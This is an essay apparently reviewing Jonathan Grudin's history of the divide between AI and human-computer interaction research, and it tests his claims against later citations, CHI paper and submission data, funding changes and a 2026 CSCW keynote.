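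A company that sells a phone with voice dialling worries instead that newcomers won't be able to start using the feature. It gives the phone to five people without instructions and asks them to call a friend. If half of all newcomers can't work out when to start speaking, the chance that at least one of the five gets stuck is 97 percent. A fault that affects one newcomer in a hundred will show up in only about 5 percent of such tests, but the company can accept that because its customers will forgive an occasional misheard name more readily than a feature they can't start.

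Each organisation's test would be a poor choice for the other, so specialists in one method had little reason to read papers based on the other. Grudin uses the Intelligent User Interfaces conference to show how this affected contact with AI. Many human factors specialists attended the first conference, in 1993. When it resumed in 1997, it moved toward AI but not toward CHI, although SIGCHI was a cosponsor.

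Lieberman (2009), in *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, adds a reason why CHI's method may have worked against AI. A program that learns from its user needs time to improve, so a short test measures it at its worst. A speech system that adapts to one person's voice might do badly in the first ten minutes and very well after a month. Lieberman recommends longer studies, and notes that personalised interfaces also make it hard to compare performance between users. This is a more specific obstacle than any Grudin names in his discussion of methods. It would have led fair-minded CHI researchers to reject AI interfaces that people might have come to like.

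### Automation, and what has arrived since 2009

Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued in 1970 that machines must understand speech to understand the context they work in, and that without this understanding they would be dangerous and unreliable. Grudin objects that computers are not dangerous as long as they "remain tools controlled by people who understand ...".

Besides an off switch, this condition requires someone who knows the situation well enough to recognise a bad action, can see what the machine is doing, and has the time and authority to stop it. People can lose that authority if they depend on the machine. In the *Life* article that Grudin cites, Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy "is like cutting off its food supply". The quotation may be no more reliable than the rest of the article, but the objection is sound.

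Autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, make the condition harder to meet. The person who set the task may not be watching when an agent makes a mistake, and may not know enough about its earlier work to recognise the mistake.

In 2009 Grudin wrote that speech technology was still far worse than people at understanding context, and he made fun of promises that genius computers would converse in iambic pentameter. AI models can now hold spoken conversations, keep track of context and write verse in any metre on request. They can also discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, two items on the list attributed to Minsky, and they can write complex programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove.

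The forecasters of the 1960s were therefore wrong about the date by decades, but right that machines could do much of this. Grudin puts two forecasts from 1999, by Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, in the same tradition. They predicted 30 to 40 years, so their dates fall between 2029 and 2039 and haven't yet passed. However, events have supported Grudin's view of the nature of intelligence. The new abilities came from programs that learn from enormous amounts of human language, with all its ambiguity, and owe little to the exact rules of the early researchers.

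### Other explanations of the divide

Henry Lieberman, who published in AI and later also at CHI, blames much of the divide between the fields on mutual misperception. He writes that HCI researchers think AI is unreliable and AI researchers think interfaces are cosmetic, and he considers both views unjustified. Early window systems such as the Xerox Star also failed with buyers, but nobody concluded that windows were a bad idea. Ordinary interfaces are also less predictable than AI's critics imply, since few people can say exactly where Microsoft Word will put a picture they insert.

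Some of Lieberman's own evidence suggests that HCI's distrust of AI had a basis. He says that overambitious claims about language and vision had "burned" some HCI projects, that many of the systems tested badly, and that promises of success after a little more work often proved illusory too. The distrust then looks like a result of the exaggerated forecasts that Grudin describes, and it may have outlasted them. On this reading, the two accounts fit together well. They would compete if misperception were the root of the problem, because better acquaintance could then have ended the separation at any time.

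Lieberman and Grudin disagree about why AI gets so little credit for its successes. Lieberman says each success becomes part of the field that uses it, so people now regard text recognition as a feature of scanners. Grudin thinks exaggerated forecasts contribute, because real achievements look small beside a promise of genius machines.

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a public debate over whether the user or the software should be in control. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the result of each reversible action. In his example, a viewer narrows a display of 1,500 films by moving sliders for length or year. Pattie Maes of MIT argued for software agents, which learn a person's interests and act without waiting for a command. One of her agents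 sold second-hand goods. The owner of a CD could tell it to ask $12, accept no less than $9 and hold out for two months.

Shneiderman wanted users to be able to predict what software would do, so that they would take responsibility for the result. Maes replied that the web was too large and changeable for anyone to manage by hand, and that people delegate when they have too much to do. She would rather have a mechanic fix her car than do it herself, however good the tools. But she called the two approaches complementary and said users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and said adaptive programs could be useful if they worked out of sight, beneath a predictable interface.

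Shneiderman later described the debate as one between machine autonomy and human agency in his article *Human-Centered AI* in Issues in Science and Technology. That makes it sound more polarised than it does in the transcript, where Maes said she preferred not to call her programs "autonomous agents".

The debate is compatible with Grudin's history, since people can disagree about control whatever their sponsors or machines, but it complicates his account in two places. First, Maes, whose work Grudin classes as primarily AI, was designing for untrained members of the public, and she described Shneiderman's users as professionals with well-organised data. This reverses Grudin's usual pairing of AI with trained staff and CHI with newcomers. Second, both speakers doubted that speech would work as a general way to use a computer. Shneiderman argued that speaking a command takes up the short-term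 memory people need for solving problems, while pointing does not. Maes, although an enthusiast for agents, thought speech useful mainly when a person's hands are busy, so by 1997 she was rejecting the forecast that had set AI against CHI a decade earlier.

Terry Winograd offers the strongest competing account. In his 2006 article "Shifting Viewpoints", he argued that the deeper split, within both AI and HCI, is between rationalistic and design-minded work. Rationalistic researchers try to capture thought or behaviour in a formal model, while design-minded researchers put something in front of people, see what happens and revise it. Winograd had criticised the rationalistic approach since the 1980s. According to The Outline's *Artificial intelligence*, his 1986 book with Fernando Flores criticised the idea that symbolic logic can represent thought, which reduces the mind to a device that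 follows formal rules.

HCI has a rationalistic tradition too. Card, Moran and Newell, who started PARC's group on the psychology of computer users, developed a model that uses the keystrokes and other steps in a task to predict how long an expert will take to do it. On the AI side, the MIT programmers whom Winograd remembered were closer to the design-minded camp. If both fields contain both camps, Grudin's two ideas of intelligence can't explain where the boundary between AI and HCI fell. His argument about goals, sponsors and machines could still explain it, because those differed between the fields.

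Winograd's career also counts against an explanation based only on money. He said that conversations with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, influenced his move to HCI. He and Flores published their critique in 1986, when AI had more money and attention than ever before.

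## Since 2009: citations and the test of the present AI boom

Researchers still cite Grudin's essay, mostly as background. The AI boom of the 2020s tests his ideas better than the citations do. Grudin forecast that AI would enter mainstream HCI research, which can be checked against the papers at later conferences. If the two fields still compete for resources as he thought they did in the 1980s, HCI should be doing badly now.

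### How later writers use the essay

On his publications page, whose newest entries date from 2020, Grudin lists eleven works as his most cited. They include a 2009 paper on early users of social networks, but not this essay. In his one-line summary of the essay, he mentions a "past rivalry for resources" and "decent prospects for a future alliance".

In *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2026) cite Grudin's essay for the idea that HCI suffers when AI flourishes, and they apply it to the present. They think most readers will agree that HCI "has been enduring a winter". As evidence, they say that HCI papers have less impact than they used to, that users are still frustrated with computers, and that products such as the Apple Vision Pro headset and the AI Pin, a wearable assistant, failed. They also complain of "rampant LLM-ification", the spread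 of research on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

This evidence does not show AI and HCI competing. None of it concerns grants or jobs that went to AI instead of HCI. The AI Pin was an AI product, so its failure hardly shows AI prospering at HCI's expense. Grudin would probably have counted the spread of language models through HCI as the meeting of the fields that he forecast. Hornbæk and colleagues propose better teaching as the remedy, which suits a field that has lost influence more than one that has lost money.

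De Choudhury, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Introduction to this special issue on unifying human computer interaction*, also cite the essay for alternating cycles in which one field flourished while the other had a "winter". They use this history to introduce their argument that the people an AI system affects should help design it. They also write that Winograd's 2006 article built on Grudin's essay, although the essay came out three years after the article.

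Both groups present Grudin's claim as more symmetrical than it was. In the essay's abstract, only AI has winters. Hornbæk and colleagues add that AI "braces for winter" when HCI has its summer, as if HCI's success could bring on AI's decline. Grudin proposed only that AI's failures freed resources for HCI.

Other writers use the essay to introduce human-centred AI, the effort to design AI around the people who use it. In *History of HCI*, a set of slides for a university course, Mutlu covers the field's landmarks, asks "But what about AI?" and shows the essay. The next slide with any text is about convergence and ends by stating that AI needs HCI to succeed in practice. *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research* (2026), a review of technology that extends human abilities, also lists the essay in its references. None of the works that discuss the claim about competition tests it.

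### From tools to partners

Grudin's later work is more about what computers had become than about the two fields. In 2009 he wrote that computers are safe while they remain tools under the control of people who understand the context. By 2016 he no longer thought "tool" was the right word for much software. In *Human-Computer Integration*, Farooq and Grudin (2016) argue that interaction is giving way to a partnership in which people and software both act with some autonomy.

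Farooq and Grudin explain the difference with two cooks. A couple hires the first, who prepares the menu they have chosen and leaves. The second belongs to the couple, notices that some ingredients are about to spoil, suggests a stir-fry instead of burgers and asks the other partner to chop the vegetables. Like the hired cook, most software used to respond to a command and then wait for the next. By 2016 an alarm clock could ring 16 minutes early because of bad weather, and an email program could sort messages by the user's relationship with each sender. Farooq and Grudin describe a continuum between the two kinds of software, and advise designers to ask what a colleague would do, who would not, for example, interrupt someone with an abrupt and opaque error message.

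The partner analogy is misleading when software takes the initiative on behalf of someone other than its user, as one of their own examples shows. Their list of ways a computer acts as a partner includes a service that chooses advertisements from a woman's browsing history. In their story she is cross about this and wonders who "ratted me out to advertisers".

Farooq and Grudin also returned to Licklider's estimate that a close partnership between people and computers would take five years to develop. They wrote that it had taken 50, and that the partnership had now begun. They were more skeptical of the Singularity, the point at which machines would surpass people, and wrote that it "has receded ever further into the future". AI's progress since then has made that judgment look premature.

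Grudin developed the theme in a 2017 book, *From Tool to Partner*. In 2018 he reviewed attempts to bring together HCI researchers from different disciplines. They had mostly relied on conferences, and he suggested that short, large events like hackathons might work better. His emphasis had changed since 2009, when he regretted that AI and HCI lacked a good place to meet. In 2020 he was one of many authors of a CHI paper on integrating people and technology.

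The 2016 article influenced some work on human-centred AI. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (*Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, 2021) borrow its account of older software and argue that an AI system can be both a tool and a teammate. But they insist that a person make the final decision, which is closer to Grudin's position in 2009. They also compare AI with the personal computer of the 1980s, whose developers neglected ordinary users until HCI emerged to help. If the comparison is right, an AI boom creates work for HCI, which is the opposite of what the competition claim implies.

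### AI enters the CHI mainstream

*A 20-Year Analysis of the Intersection of HCI and AI Research*, by Feng, Li and colleagues, starts from Grudin's essay and tests whether the fields' topics have converged. The researchers collected about 14,000 papers published between 2001 and 2021 at CHI and at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects got similar lists, then compared every year of one conference with every year of the other. CHI papers became steadily more like NeurIPS papers, but NeurIPS papers hardly moved towards CHI.

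Feng and colleagues conclude that AI influences HCI more than HCI influences AI. Similarity alone can't establish influence, since both conferences may have followed the technology industry. But the result shows movement mostly on the HCI side, which fits Grudin's expectation that the fields would meet as CHI researchers took up AI when it became widely available.

The data end the year before ChatGPT appeared. Rock Yuren Pang, who worked on that study, later led a closer examination of language models at CHI, *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025). The team searched the titles and abstracts of all 4,077 full papers from 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "Claude", and found 152 relevant papers. To check for missed papers, they read 200 of the excluded papers and found one more, bringing the total to 153, or just under 4 percent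 of the full papers. At that rate the search missed about 20 others, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about a hundred.

The 4 percent is an average over five years in which the subject grew quickly. In *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify papers from 77 computer science conferences, and put the share at CHI above 10 percent by 2024. They also counted older models such as BERT, which Pang and colleagues left out. This explains some of the gap, but together the two results suggest that most of the papers came at the end of the period.

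Neither figure covers AI as a whole. Prochaska (2026), in *Industrial Illusions*, estimates that the share of CHI papers focused on AI rose from about 19 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2026. He used AI to sort the papers by title and abstract, calls the numbers very rough, and asks readers to check them. Even if the 2026 figure is ten points too high, AI has become one of CHI's main subjects, as Grudin forecast.

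The contact between AI and HCI is more limited in kind than Grudin and the editors of the special issue hoped. Pang and colleagues found that CHI researchers used language models in five ways: to run a new system, to help with research tasks such as analysing data, to stand in for human participants, as an object of study, and as a topic for interviews with users. Writing and communication was the largest area, with 35 papers, followed by productivity tools, with 26, and education, with 22. Few papers contributed new theory or methods. Most papers relied on closed models, whose workings companies keep private, and the researchers often worried that nobody could reproduce their results.

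The special issue's editors had recommended designing the interaction and the algorithm together. In most of this work, researchers can't do that because they use closed models and can design only the interaction. De Choudhury and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had yet to see a "convincing marriage" of the fields, and in much of the later work the two seem more like a supplier and its customers. HCI has also had some influence on AI. Pang and colleagues note that AI researchers now train models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a technique that draws on HCI's methods.

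### Twice as many papers

CHI received 3,182 complete submissions in 2023, 4,046 in 2024, 5,014 in 2025 and 6,730 in 2026, according to *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes* (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga). The number more than doubled in three years, although the same post gives the growth since 2023 as 57 percent. *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 1,702 of the 2026 papers, about a quarter, and needed more than 4,900 reviewers besides its own committee. Submissions grew significantly in all of the 18 subcommittees except those for new devices and visualisation, and grew most in learning, health and design.

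Submissions to CHI, HCI's main conference, doubled in years when AI had more money and attention than ever before. This is strong evidence against the version of Grudin's claim in the body of the essay, that HCI languishes when AI is ascendant. The milder version, that HCI grows more slowly than it otherwise would, is harder to refute because nobody knows how many papers CHI would have received without the AI boom.

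AI papers seem to explain most of CHI's growth, but not all of it. If submissions had the same mix of subjects as the published papers, Prochaska's estimates suggest that AI-focused submissions rose from about 600 in 2023 to 2,800 in 2026, and all others from about 2,600 to 3,900. AI would then account for more than 60 percent of the growth, but other submissions would still have grown by half. The assumption fails if reviewers accept AI papers at a different rate from others.

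Submissions are also a poor measure of a field's resources. Researchers can write papers faster with AI, and Pang and colleagues cite a survey of 950,965 papers that found a significant rise in AI-assisted writing, especially in computer science. CHI rejects three papers in four, and some are resubmitted the next year and counted again. People may also submit more when jobs are scarce, because they need longer publication lists to compete. Interest in a field and its funding can move in opposite directions, as they did for AI in the 1970s, when SIGART's membership grew while the leading laboratories lost funding.

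### Grants, jobs and a keynote

There is much less evidence on funding. In a letter to researchers, NSF (2026) listed six sections in its reorganised computing directorate, including "Human-Centered Computing and Education". HCI therefore still has a named place at the agency, now shared with education, but the letter gives no budgets. It mentions AI, along with quantum information science and biotechnology, as an area for "transformational investments".

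Under another change in the letter, programme officers may now decide how many reviews a proposal needs. This is relevant to Grudin's stories from the 1990s, in which NSF managers used HCI money for AI topics. Officers could use this freedom to favour any subject, including HCI, but with fewer reviews, fewer outsiders could object. Award records by topic from before and after the change would show whether money had moved.

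Prochaska writes that the United States has cut national science funding significantly, that HCI jobs appear to be shrinking, and that Microsoft Research is closing its Social Media Collective, a well-known group that studied technology and society. He gives no totals for grants or jobs. If he is right, HCI is short of money during an AI boom, as expected under the competition claim. But a general cut to science is not a transfer of money to AI, and it would have hurt HCI even if AI had been out of favour.

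Prochaska's article is mainly about the keynote by Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind at the 2026 conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work (CSCW), which studies how people work together through computers. Morris has been a member of the CSCW community for decades. She asked the audience to raise their hands by employer, and nearly everyone worked at a university. By his account, she then argued that HCI researchers must adapt to a future in which the leading AI companies set the direction, or be left behind. She proposed studying subjects such as collaboration between people and AI, personal relationships with AI, and work in which an AI directs people to carry out tasks for it in the physical world.

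Prochaska saw an "implied threat" in this, though he thinks Morris meant well and notes that she was trying to be provocative. He asks what researchers would gain by following the agenda of companies that offer so little in return. Google DeepMind sponsored CSCW at a level that costs between $5,000 and $10,000, and Google gave CHI $50,000. These sums are too small to buy a field's agenda. The companies' influence more likely comes from their control of the models and many of the remaining jobs, and from researchers' fear of becoming irrelevant.

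He also suspects that this influence favours research that accepts the companies' assumptions. His figures offer mixed support. At CSCW, about 24 percent of AI papers took a critical view in both 2023 and 2026. At CHI, which has far more company sponsorship, the proportion was lower but rose from 7 to about 13 percent. AI papers also more than doubled their share of all CHI papers, so critical AI papers rose from a little over 1 percent of the total to more than 5 percent.

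The keynote suggests a different form of competition from that of the 1980s, when the prospect of intelligent machines gave students a reason to avoid HCI. Morris urged HCI researchers to stay in their field and study AI. If they do, HCI can gain papers while its other subjects lose attention.

### The dividing forces in 2009 and 2026

AI and HCI have nearly swapped sponsors. Companies, not governments, now pay for most AI development, and they also led the early research on language models. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second in the number of language model papers every year from 2019 to 2023, which they attribute partly to its vast computing resources. Universities have since caught up in the number of papers, but producing a paper costs much less than training a leading model. Judging by the audience at CSCW, HCI researchers work largely in universities and so depend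 more on public money.

The platforms of AI and HCI have converged for using models but not for building them. Anyone with a phone can use a leading model, and most users do so by choice, like the people CHI has always studied. Very few organisations can afford to build one.

The time horizons have changed as well. AI companies still have distant goals, but they now release new products every few months. HCI researchers, who used to work on shorter timescales than AI researchers, now have trouble keeping up. Hornbæk and colleagues want students to learn how to design evaluations that people can still trust after the next language model comes out.

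| Force | 2009 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | AI: mainly governments. CHI: mainly industry | AI: mainly companies. HCI: largely universities, with some public and company money |
| Cost of machines | Some AI runs on an ordinary PC or web server | Far higher for developing leading models; low for using them |
| Time horizon | AI: distant goals. CHI: products close to widespread use | AI: distant goals and frequent products. HCI: studies that new models can quickly make out of date |
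| Type of user | AI: often trained staff with no choice. CHI: people who choose to use a product | AI and HCI: largely the same people, most of whom use AI by choice |
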